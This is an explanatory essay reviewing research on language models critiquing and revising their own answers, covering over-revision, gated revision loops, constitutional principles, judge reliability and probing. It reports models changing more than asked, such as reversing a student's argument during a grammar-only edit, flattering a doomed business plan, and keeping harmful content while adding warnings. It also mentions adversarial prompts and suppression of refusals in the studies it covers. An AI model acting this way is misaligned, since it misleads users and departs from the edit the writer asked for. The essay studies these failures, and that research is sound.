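Suppose the critique of the scooter answer is right and names the council's ban. The model still has to change the answer, and it can change too little or too much. If it adds "do check the local rules" but keeps its advice to order the scooters, the breach remains. If it rewrites the whole answer, it may fix the breach but lose a correct remark about what each ride costs. Over-revision means changing parts of a draft that were already sound.

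Language models often change too much when they revise, unlike inexperienced writers, who mostly change too little. However, most of the evidence about models comes from having them edit text that people wrote.

### Students and models revise the same essays

The largest comparison uses essays about self-driving cars from the collection that *ArgRewrite V.2* describes. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote a draft and revised it after an expert commented on it. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) reproduces the assignment, which was to write an opinion piece for a Pittsburgh newspaper explaining the cars' advantages and disadvantages and then taking a side. In a sample of the feedback, the expert tells a student that she answered only part of the assignment and that her position is unclear.

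Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could then compare the models' second drafts with those the students had written without a model. They used five instructions:

| Type of revision | What the prompt asked the model to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
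| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers computed an embedding of each draft and plotted it on a two-dimensional map, with an arrow from the first draft to the second. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, whichever model had done the editing. The models' arrows ended in a part of the map that contained no student essays.

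The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. The researchers measured this with a score that rises from 0 as the word frequencies of two texts diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5-mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. The three models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than about 5%.

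Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. The map alone can't establish this, because embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. If a model removes "I" from every essay and adds adjectives, the essays may all move the same way on the map even if no argument changes. The counts of emotional words are also ambiguous, since positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. The researchers say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count of essays that changed sides.

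One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The student's sentence had no grammatical mistake, but the model reversed the comparison, which now contradicts the conclusion it is meant to support. The model also dropped "perhaps" and turned a doubt about the cars into a plan for introducing them.

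In another essay, the student's opening paragraph listed four objections to self-driving cars before arguing in favor of the cars. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. The new paragraph is smoother, but the assignment required writers to explain the disadvantages. Unless the student did so later in the essay, the revision broke a requirement that the draft had met.

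### What the instructions asked for

The instructions allowed some of the large changes, so those changes aren't evidence that models ignore instructions. Completion and expansion both require new material. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal revision as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and limited only its length. A model could have replaced every sentence and still followed that prompt.

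The grammar instruction is a better test of restraint, and the models did hold back when given it. On one version of the map, without the expert's comments, grammar revisions moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, while minimal revisions moved them by 0.347 and 0.240.

Adding the expert's comments weakened this restraint. On a second version of the map, which used a different embedding, the shift from grammar revisions rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. This is probably because the comments were partly about content, and a model told to correct only the grammar has conflicting instructions if it is also told that the essay's position is unclear. For general revisions, the comments seem to have had the opposite effect, since emotional wording changed less when the models had the comments.

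The same conflict can arise in a critique-and-revise loop. If a critique lists problems with an answer's tone, evidence and length, the model may try to fix all three, even when instructed to fix only the breach of a principle.

### Whether the students are the right standard

Abdulhai and colleagues argue that a model should ideally produce what the writer would have produced with enough time and effort. The students' second drafts are only a rough guide to that. Students tend to revise less than their drafts need, so a short arrow might mean that a student ignored good advice. But when annotators counted these students' revisions by sentence, content changes outnumbered surface changes.

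The models were also editing other people's text. An edit that reverses a student's view about self-driving cars is a loss even if the new essay is better written. When a model revises its own answer, there may be no such view to protect, and the style would probably shift less because the draft is already in the model's style. The reversed comparison is more worrying for self-critique because it shows that a model can change the meaning of a sentence that needed no correction. Such a change could create a breach in an answer about medicines or the law.

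Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. People who had the model generate much of their text were 69% more likely to end up neutral than those without a model. People who used it mainly for information or comments wrote essays much like those written without one. The participants chose how to use the model, so people with firm opinions may have preferred to write for themselves. But the result fits the idea that a model's criticism is safer than its rewriting, at least when the writer decides what to do with the criticism.

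### Wider edits than people make

Newer and larger models also edit widely. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied keystroke records of people revising abstracts for 45 computer science papers. Each paper had one abstract written by its authors and one by an AI system. The researchers selected 200 stretches of editing and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the same text that the people had edited.

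One prompt gave general advice about abstracts, a second gave a detailed rubric, and a third told the model to keep to the scope of the person's edit. The edits divided as follows:

| Editor | Word | Phrase | Sentence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 53% | 37% |
| Models with general advice | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Models with the rubric | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Models with the scope specified | 1% | 46% | 53% |

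The third prompt removed most of the difference, but the models still made more large edits than people did. Da Silva and colleagues point out that users may have trouble spotting such changes, especially in a long text, and that the changes can build up over an editing session.

It seems that a tight limit on scope can prevent useful repairs as well as needless ones. The researchers scored the texts on several qualities, including "agency", or how clearly the sentences show who does what. Among texts that had scored poorly for agency, the models gained 12.9 percentile points with the rubric but only 6.3 when they had to keep to the person's scope. The gains in economy and structure also roughly halved. The rubric described the qualities that the researchers measured, which may explain part of its advantage.

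When the models revised whole abstracts with the rubric, the benefit depended on the quality of the original. Abstracts in the lower half rose from about the 27th percentile to the 47th, averaged over the five qualities. Those in the upper half fell from the 74th to the 60th for coherence and from the 76th to the 64th for framing (the placement of context and claims), but changed little on the other three qualities.

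A model would produce roughly this pattern if it replaced each abstract with its own typical abstract, which would be better than a poor original and worse than a good one. Part of the pattern could also be a statistical effect, since texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average after almost any change. People over-revised in a similar way, improving weak passages and harming strong ones, and overall they barely improved the abstracts.

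None of these scores measures adherence to a value. But if the same pattern holds for values, a self-critique loop will help most when an answer seriously breaches them and do the most harm when the answer was already excellent.

### A model that replaced nearly every clue

In the abstracts study, nobody offered the models the option of leaving the text as it was. The researchers behind *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* did offer it, in a version of the word game Codenames. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain target words and away from others. The pair gains a point for each target word and loses one for each wrong guess. Each model gave a clue, reviewed it and either kept or replaced it. Over 400 games, the results were:

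| Model | Clues replaced | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 38.4% | 1.890 | 2.068 |
| Mistral Large | 47.8% | 1.178 | 1.215 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.2% | 0.950 | 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.0% | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.889 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 99% of its clues and was the only model whose score fell. With so many replaced, it can hardly have been selecting the bad ones. Its review added little more than a second attempt, which was worse on average than the first.

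But a high revision rate doesn't always lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5 also doesn't always revise this much. In Wordle, where the player gets feedback on each guess at a hidden word, it changed 30.3% of its guesses and scored higher. The researchers treat the Codenames result as a failure of one model on one task, and suggest that an unusually high revision rate is a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting.

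A very low revision rate can also indicate a problem. Mistral Large changed almost none of its Wordle guesses, even though it scored only 0.018 out of 1.

Like many questions about values, a turn in Codenames can have several good answers and no single correct one. A model that thinks its task is to improve an answer can nearly always find a different one, even if it isn't better. A developer who runs a critique-and-revise loop on everyday answers could start by counting how many it changes. If it changes 99% of them and most were already sound, the loop isn't distinguishing good drafts from bad ones.

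### Revising only after a low rating

A developer can try to prevent needless changes by having the model rewrite only drafts that fail a test. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model's own ratings as the test. The model first writes an answer with the whole constitution in its prompt. It then rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and writes a critique and a revision only if at least one rating is below 3.

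The researchers compared this gated loop with one they had adapted from Self-Refine, the comment-and-rewrite method. The adapted loop comes close to forcing a revision, but the model can still keep its draft. The model has to begin its critique with the words "Problems identified", and its scoring instructions include a warning that most good answers don't deserve full marks, but the critique ends with a yes or no on whether the answer needs revision. Bell and colleagues report that 60% more answers needed revision under one constitution than under the other, so the model must have kept at least about three in eight drafts under the second.

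That second constitution had three principles, honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which GPT-4.1-mini, the model in this test, already followed well. The other had twelve unfamiliar principles, such as using gentle humour, including a poetic framing and considering the consequences for seven generations. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers on each principle. The violation rates were:

| Procedure | Familiar constitution | Unfamiliar constitution |
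|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.267% | 7.717% |
| Gated loop | 0.200% | 3.450% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 0.600% | 1.838% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, all rounds | 0.533% | 1.400% |

On the familiar constitution, one round of the Self-Refine loop more than doubled the violation rate, while the gated loop lowered it slightly. But the percentages are tiny. Bell and colleagues used sets of 500 prompts. If each answer was judged on three principles, there would be 1,500 ratings per set, and the four percentages would correspond exactly to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations.

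These counts give some reason to suspect that revision harmed good answers, but they are too small to establish it. If the Self-Refine loop had no effect on the true violation rate, 13 violations would still split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. In the comparison with the gated loop, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time. The difference between 4 and 3 is a single rating. A judge model slightly too strict or too lenient on a handful of answers could have reversed the order.

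The results for the unfamiliar constitution are much firmer, and the Self-Refine loop, which revised more readily, clearly did better. Twelve principles would give 6,000 ratings, so violations fell from about 463 to 207 with the gated loop and to about 110 after one round of the Self-Refine loop.

### Why the same loop can help and harm

The base rate of violations can explain both results, because a loop helps only if it removes more violations than it creates. On the familiar constitution, there were only 4 violations to remove and 1,496 sound ratings that revision could turn into violations. On the unfamiliar one, there were 463 violations to remove.

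If one round of the Self-Refine loop repaired 83% of violations and turned 0.56% of sound ratings into violations under both constitutions, it would produce the reported results. On the familiar constitution, it would leave fewer than one of the old violations and create about eight, for a total of 9. On the unfamiliar one, it would leave about 79 and create about 31, for a total of 110. Repairs and new violations would balance at a starting violation rate of about 0.67%, which lies between the two constitutions' starting rates. The match shows that the loop need not have been any worse at revising under the familiar constitution, but it isn't evidence that 83% and 0.56% are the true rates, since they were chosen to fit.

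A gate that sends only low-rated drafts to revision lowers both the rate at which the loop repairs bad answers and the rate at which it spoils sound ones, as does letting the model reply "no change needed". If the gate chose drafts at random, both rates would fall in the same proportion, and the violation rate at which revision breaks even would stay the same. The gate lowers that break-even rate only if the model gives low ratings to bad drafts more often than to good ones.

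The gate also saves computation. On the familiar constitution, the gated loop used an average of 591 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 4,502 for one round of the Self-Refine loop. On the unfamiliar constitution it used 3,717, compared with 7,277.

The gate's drawback is that some violations remain. Under the unfamiliar constitution, the gated loop removed about 55% of the violations on balance, and one round of the Self-Refine loop removed about 76%. The gate may not explain all of that difference, because the two loops also used different prompts, examples and scoring scales. But any gate based on self-rating will miss the violations that the model can't recognize. If a model sincerely rates its flattering scooter answer 4 out of 5 for frankness, the loop stops and the user orders the scooters based on that answer.

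Self-rating can also be too strict. Bell and colleagues found that the model tended to report violations where the judge would not have, so some sound answers still went on to revision.

### A repair that damages something else

A gate controls whether the model revises, but not how much it changes the draft. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for more ways to take notes during lectures. The model's answer explains four methods, mentions note-taking during the Industrial Revolution and ends by offering more detail. The model rates this answer 2 for giving priority to local resources and at least 3 on the other nine principles in the test's constitution, so only that principle needs attention.

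The revised answer recommends campus workshops, tutoring centres and libraries under nearly every heading. The model removes most of the instructions to make room for these recommendations. The first draft explained that a mind map starts with the main topic in the centre and branches out to related ideas, but the revision only advises asking the tutoring centre about visual learning and using the library's study spaces. The model also removes the historical reference, although another principle called for references to major events in American history.

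The critique's general warning against losing the original explanation was not enough. A stricter procedure would have the model rate the revision on every principle and go back to the draft if any rating had dropped. That might have caught the missing history, but perhaps not the missing instructions, since no principle required the answer to explain how to take notes.

Another option is to let the model change only the passages that the critique identifies. In this case, adding one sentence about the campus learning centre would have been enough. The scooter answer needs more extensive changes. If the model could change only the sentence that calls the plan brilliant, it might mention the ban there and still tell the user to order the scooters in the next paragraph.

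## Whether revised answers break fewer principles

In most experiments, answers break fewer principles after critique and revision than before. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from revising. Kamoi and colleagues objected that nobody had told the model in Constitutional AI to be harmless before it wrote its first draft.

### Two early results

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions in Constitutional AI with three preference models. One was trained on people's choices of the more harmless of two answers, another on their choices of the more helpful answer, and the third on both. With each revision, the harmlessness and combined scores rose, while the helpfulness score fell.

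The fall in helpfulness isn't necessarily a problem. The prompts asked for harmful things, and a preference model trained only on what people find helpful may well give a higher score to an answer that explains how to get into the neighbour's wifi. It would be a problem if revision made answers to innocent questions vaguer or more timid, but harmful prompts can't test for that.

Bai and colleagues warn that preference scores become less reliable at the top of the scale, so the harmlessness of later revisions may have improved less than their scores did. They also suspect that their preference data rewarded evasive answers, although they found few evasive answers among the revisions. The number of principles in the constitution had no significant effect on the harmlessness score, which would make sense if the model was mostly responding to a general request to be harmless, whichever principle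 the researchers drew.

The other early result comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters and concluded that the ability to avoid bias on request appears at about 22 billion. In the largest model, the instruction to be unbiased cut the bias score by about 43% on its own, and adding written reasoning brought the total fall to 84%.

The stereotype questions are weak evidence for a threshold at 22 billion parameters, because smaller models had bias scores close to zero without any instruction, which left almost nothing to correct. The test with pronouns and occupations is more convincing. Without an instruction, models of every size tended to choose pronouns in line with the real share of women in an occupation, and a simple instruction weakened this tendency only in models of at least that size.

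But these models had no draft to revise, so the results show only what an instruction can do before the model answers.

*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024) reports how many bad answers disappeared after the model reflected on them and how many sound answers survived. These figures give the repair rate (r) and the share of sound drafts spoiled (b), and so the violation rate at which the loop would break even:

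| Kind of violation | Bad answers repaired (r) | Sound answers spoiled (b) | Break-even violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 75.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Gender-biased | 77% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Partisan | 100% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Reflection removed every partisan answer, but at these rates it would do more harm than good if fewer than about 11% of drafts were partisan. The study also found that the outcome depended on the wording of both the first prompt and the reflection prompt. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model that gets the principles in its first prompt but doesn't revise its answers.

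### Telling the model the principles first

Reflect, the gated loop that Bell and colleagues designed, has this control because the model has the whole constitution when it writes its first answer. That answer is both the control and the draft, so comparing it with the final answer shows what the self-rating, critique and revision add. The loop can repeat, but the researchers ran it once per prompt. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B on two sets of 500 prompts, each with its own constitution. Most of the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

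| Constitution | Model | Violation rate when told only | Violation rate when told and revised | Net share of violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 55% |
| Twelve principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% | 72% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 27% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| Ten principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 6.0% | 64% |
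| Ten principles | Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 7.7% | 45% |

All six reductions are statistically significant, so revision removed violations that telling the model the principles had not prevented. The improvement is harder to see in the average scores. GPT-4.1-mini's average on the twelve principles rose only from 4.55 to 4.65 out of 5, because most of its answers already scored well and violations were rare.

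The twelve principles call for things like poetic framing, gentle humour and historical precedents, so a model that declined harmful requests in one line would break most of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's starting violation rate of 47.3% therefore doesn't mean that half its drafts were dangerous. These requirements may also explain why Mistral-7B, probably the weakest of the three models, had the fewest violations before revision.

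The control also doesn't rule out other explanations. The gain may have come from the extra attempt or the narrower instruction in the revision prompt, with the critique contributing little. The revision prompt singled out the principles with low ratings and included a worked example, while the first prompt did neither. When GPT-4.1-mini worked with the twelve principles, the whole procedure used about five times as many tokens as the first answer alone. A stricter comparison would put a worked example in the first prompt, or have the model write several answers and keep the one it rates highest.

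Revision did not noticeably reduce factual accuracy. On 500 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.6% when it saw only the question. Its score fell to 85.8% with the twelve principles in its instructions and stayed there after the full loop.

### Principles that an extra sentence can satisfy

One of the twelve principles is to "include a historical parallel from a non-Western context when applicable." A model can follow it by adding a sentence about the Ottoman Empire to an otherwise unchanged answer. Another principle, to avoid extreme refusals and endorsements, may require the model to change its decision about whether to help. A drop in the violation rate is stronger evidence of better adherence to values if it includes fewer violations of principles like the second.

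By a rough count, a model could satisfy ten of the twelve principles by adding a sentence or two for each. It could satisfy about half of the ten-principle constitution the same way. A model can add a reference to U.S. history, a quick check or a local resource, but if an answer takes sides in a geopolitical dispute, adding a paragraph won't change that.

Bell and colleagues report that the largest gains typically came from the most challenging principles. Those principles also had the most room for improvement, so the result doesn't show which kind of principle improved. In a constitution of ten principles, each one can add up to 10 percentage points to the violation rate. If GPT-4.1-mini's drafts almost never mentioned U.S. history and its revisions almost always did, that change alone could account for its entire 8.4-point fall. The same change could account for Mistral-7B's 6.2-point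 fall, but not quite all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 10.9-point fall.

In one published transcript, Mistral-7B offers a checklist to a parent who has decided to use a chart and an allowance to get a child to do chores. The model rates its answer 1 for U.S. history and at least 3 for everything else. The revision mentions the Great Depression twice and the Underground Railroad once, but the checklist gives the same practical advice as before.

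The revision also deletes a passage saying that every child is unique and that the parent might try different methods. The model had cited this passage when it gave the draft a 3 on not prescribing a single cultural norm. In its place, the revision tells the parent that it is "essential to instill these values in our children". In satisfying a principle about history, the revision weakens the answer on one about respecting different ways of life.

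Bell and colleagues explain their method with a question about where to buy a gun to protect a family. The draft lists licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and tells the user to check the local rules. The model gives the draft a 2 on one of the example constitution's four principles, considering different cultural perspectives. The revision adds that some communities see guns as a matter of protection and tradition while others put safety and regulation first. Faigley and Witte would call this a text-base change because it adds new information, but it doesn't change the advice on where to buy a gun.

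Another of the four principles is to ask a clarifying question when the answer depends on missing context. The draft states that the availability of guns depends on the user's location, but it doesn't ask where the user lives. The model rates the draft 3 on this principle, just high enough to avoid a flag. The revision adds the missing perspective but still doesn't ask the question, which would have required a different kind of reply.

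In a third transcript, a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. GPT-4.1-mini's draft already declines, but the model rates it 1 for humour. The revision adds a joke comparing a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. The principle asks for gentle humour only "where culturally appropriate", and humour is questionable in a reply to someone who wants to hurt people. The draft may therefore not have broken the principle, despite its low rating.

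The revision prompt probably encourages models to add material, because its only worked example shows an addition. In the example, the question is "Why do we sleep?" and the principle is about including an animal. The revised answer keeps the original sentence and adds a comparison with a hibernating bear.

These transcripts are illustrations, so they can't establish how often revision changed a decision. The same researchers got a little more evidence from another test, in which they replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a three-principle constitution and ran the loop on 500 prompts meant to provoke harm. The answers became more combative in tone but, according to the researchers, still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Harmlessness scores averaged 4.68, compared with 4.95 under the normal constitution.

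Here it was fortunate that the self-critique loop changed the tone more than the decision. But developers train models heavily to refuse such requests, and a few lines in a prompt may not overcome that training. Models don't get such training for advice about a scooter business, so that advice may be easier to change.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to the comparison with five models in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. They replaced the ratings with a simple choice between keeping and revising the draft. Their main subject is a way of training models to revise, but they also compared untrained models that only knew the principles with the same models when prompted to critique and revise. Across all the tests, the two procedures produced these refusals:

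| | Told only | Told and prompted to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refusals | 3,224 | 3,175 |
| Refusals with no explanation or alternative | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Refusals that offered an alternative | 66.4% | 72.5% |

Prompted revision hardly changed how often the models refused, though some responses may have become refusals while a similar number stopped being refusals. It did change what the refusals contained, which can be a real improvement. For example, a person who asks how to steal food is better off if the refusal includes the address of a food bank. Adding a sentence is inadequate only when the principle required something else.

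The five models also differed widely in how often they chose to keep a draft. The share of drafts they revised ranged from 21% to 99%. A developer who copies the prompt from a published experiment can't assume that another model will be as selective as the one tested.

### How far to trust the judge

The violation rates in the Reflect experiment depend on GPT-4.1's scores. To check those scores, Bell and colleagues had 50 people rate answers on the same principles. GPT-4.1 and the human raters agreed on whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time for the ten-principle constitution and 81% for the twelve-principle one. The human raters agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time, respectively.

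These figures sound better than they are, because violations were fairly rare for most of the models. Two raters who each labeled a random 10% of the answers as violations would agree 82% of the time. The distances between scores on the five-point scale are more informative. For the twelve principles, the judge's scores differed from people's by 0.71 points on average, while people's scores differed from one another's by 1.09. For the ten principles, the judge did slightly worse, differing from people by 1.03 points, while people differed from one another by 0.94.

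The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But both could make the same mistake of giving an answer credit just for mentioning a principle. Bell and colleagues think their judge probably favoured answers that explicitly list each principle, and revision tends to produce such answers.

An example in the judge's instructions may have encouraged this. In it, a parent asks for help with a daughter who has been in a fight and won't talk. The assistant compares itself to a trained service animal and asks to hear more. This useless reply is scored as violating nine of the twelve principles, but it gets 4 out of 5 for avoiding anthropocentrism, which means considering animals and the environment. A judge that learned from this example might give credit for almost any mention of an animal.

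In the follow-up, Bell and colleagues used a judge model from a different company than the model that had guided the training, and checked its judgments against those of 162 people. Each comparison paired an answer from a model trained to revise with one from the untrained version. Most people preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91.3%. The judge's results may therefore overstate the benefit a little, though both sets of results favored the trained model.

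A bias of that size could explain much of Mistral-7B's drop from 4.0% to 2.9% on the twelve principles, but it could hardly explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop from 47.3% to 13.3%. Haiku's revised answers probably did contain far more of what the constitution required.

### Laws in place of general principles

A principle such as "avoid harmful content" leaves the model to work out what counts as harm, while a law is usually more definite. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested whether articles of the French penal code would work better than Anthropic's principles.

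A classifier first sorts the user's prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. The model under test answers the prompt. It then receives the articles that the researchers chose for that theme and has to explain whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them, "even minimally". Finally, it revises the answer. The researchers compared one round of this procedure with four rounds of Anthropic's loop on 1,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5 judged these shares of the answers harmful:

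| Model | First answer | After four rounds with Anthropic's principles | After one round with penal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was stricter but ranked the procedures in the same order. The method with penal articles also took less than half as long per prompt.

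The difference between the methods is large, but it may not be because the law is more specific. The classifier had already identified the kind of crime to look for, which is a form of external feedback when a different model writes the answer. The revision prompt was also stricter than Anthropic's. It ruled out anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context", and presenting a request as fiction is a common way around safeguards. To isolate the effect of the articles, the researchers would have to replace them with a general principle while keeping the classifier and the stricter prompt. They mention preliminary evidence that full articles work better than the theme's name alone, but give no figures.

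Also, no group of models saw the articles before answering. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared in the first answer if the models had known which laws applied.

We can't learn much about usefulness from the scores either. Delage and colleagues asked the judges to mark an answer down if it became substantially less relevant, for example by being purely evasive. Yet in every case, the share of answers that passed this test and the share still judged harmful add up to exactly 100%, so it seems that almost no harmless answer failed for being useless. The revised answers may have been useful, or the judges may have looked only at harm. Since every prompt came from an adversarial collection, the experiment can't show how often the loop would answer an innocent request with a lecture on criminal law.

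A specific norm can also be too narrow. The collection's only article on confidential information makes it a crime to disclose what one learned through a position, profession or temporary assignment. Read literally, it doesn't cover a stranger who wants help finding an ex-partner's address. No article forbids telling someone that a doomed business plan is brilliant. Delage and colleagues acknowledge that broad principles cover harms their five themes leave out.

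Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, isolated specificity better by changing only the wording of an instruction. In one test, a model had to choose a pronoun for someone in a given occupation. The researchers counted "they" as fair and tried three instructions:

- avoid bias and gender stereotyping
- avoid perpetuating gender stereotypes for a given occupation
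- answer with the pronoun "they"

For models with at least 3.8 billion parameters, the general instruction helped and the more detailed second one helped more. The 70-billion-parameter model, the largest, gained only slightly from the extra detail because it was already nearly unbiased. The third instruction produced perfect scores, but it revealed the answer.

The second instruction is the useful one for anyone writing a constitution, because it tells the model where to look for the fault without telling it what to write. But like Ganguli and colleagues, these researchers gave the instruction before the model answered, so the result is only indirect evidence about revision. A more specific principle might help a model find a fault in its draft, or it might mainly help it avoid the fault in the first place.

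### Whether small models can do it

The same experiment casts doubt on the threshold of 22 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that every model they tested with at least 3.8 billion parameters became fairer when told to. Two models with fewer than a billion couldn't answer in the right format, and one with a billion got worse. The model with 3.8 billion, Microsoft's Phi-3, did better on the stereotype questions than Llama 2 models up to 18 times its size, which the researchers attribute to its safety training. Since the models also came from different families, 3.8 billion is better understood as the size of one well-trained model than as a general minimum.

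Obeying an instruction to be fair is also weak evidence that a model recognises unfairness. The 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models became less fair on every task when the researchers told them to give biased answers, so such models will follow a constitution whether its principles are good or bad.

Small models did benefit from revision in the Reflect experiment, in which Bell and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 on the twelve principles. Revision raised the average score of the smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, from 4.10 to 4.61, slightly above the next size up without revision. The largest rose only from 4.85 to 4.93. The smallest model had the most room to improve, and many of the principles needed only an extra sentence, which a small model can write.

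Removing harmful content is a harder test. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers first edited each model internally to suppress refusals, so that any improvement would have to come from critique and revision. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The critique prompt asked whether the answer was harmful and recommended a refusal only "if necessary". The researchers found that this wording prevented needless changes to harmless answers.

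The two models based on Meta's Llama 3.1 improved most. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and its revisions contained no harmful answers in several of the six categories. This is limited evidence because each category had only 15 requests, and a model that still gave harmful answers 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 15 attempts. The other two models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, improved less. Some critiques even included suggestions for making a harmful answer more harmful.

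The researchers suggest that a model's architecture affects how well self-critique works, but the internal editing could also explain the difference between models. The editing barely affected the Llama-based models' scores on most other tests, while Qwen 2.5's score on a test of everyday morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. The edited Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. A critique request that offered a choice of possible faults, like the cards that Scardamalia and Bereiter gave to children, might therefore have worked better for this model than an open question.

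The models also failed in different ways. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 mostly didn't identify their answers as harmful. Llama 3.1 often did, but kept the harmful content and added warnings. In the wifi example, that would mean telling the user that hacking is illegal and still recommending the app.

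## What self-correction changes inside the model

Adding a warning to a harmful answer corrects it only superficially. In 2024, researchers at Michigan State University proposed that moral self-correction is generally superficial. They argued that an instruction to be fair or inoffensive gives the model a shortcut to a better answer without removing the bias or toxicity behind the bad one. Much of their evidence for this "superficial hypothesis" comes from measurements inside the model.

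### Reading a model with a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in the model Mistral 7B). People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to predict whether an online comment was labeled toxic, using the comment's average hidden state in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used 561,808 labeled comments, and the probe was right 94% of the time on comments held back from training.

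A trained probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Together the weights define a direction, like an arrow that points towards toxicity, and a hidden state is another arrow in the same space. The cosine similarity between the two is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A higher similarity indicates more toxic text, as measured by the probe.

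Even an accurate probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that the model may not use that information when it writes, and that a probe can score well just by memorising particular words.

### The evidence for the superficial hypothesis

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studied Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. The model chose "he", "she" or "they" for people in various occupations, answered stereotype questions like the one about the grandfather and the Uber, and continued sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. The researchers repeated a general instruction, such as "do not rely on stereotypes", for five rounds on the questions and ten on the continuations.

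The instruction helped on all three tests. Scores on the questions peaked in the first round, while the continuations kept getting less toxic for several rounds.

The researchers then compared hidden states with and without the instruction. They used a toxicity probe for the continuations and, for the questions, measured similarity to the hidden states of ten biased statements, since people often imply a stereotype without stating it. The early layers showed no clear difference. The instruction moved the hidden states slightly toward less bias from about layer 15 of 32 on the questions, and slightly toward less toxicity from about layer 23 on the continuations. The toxicity readings ranged only from about 0.98 to 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

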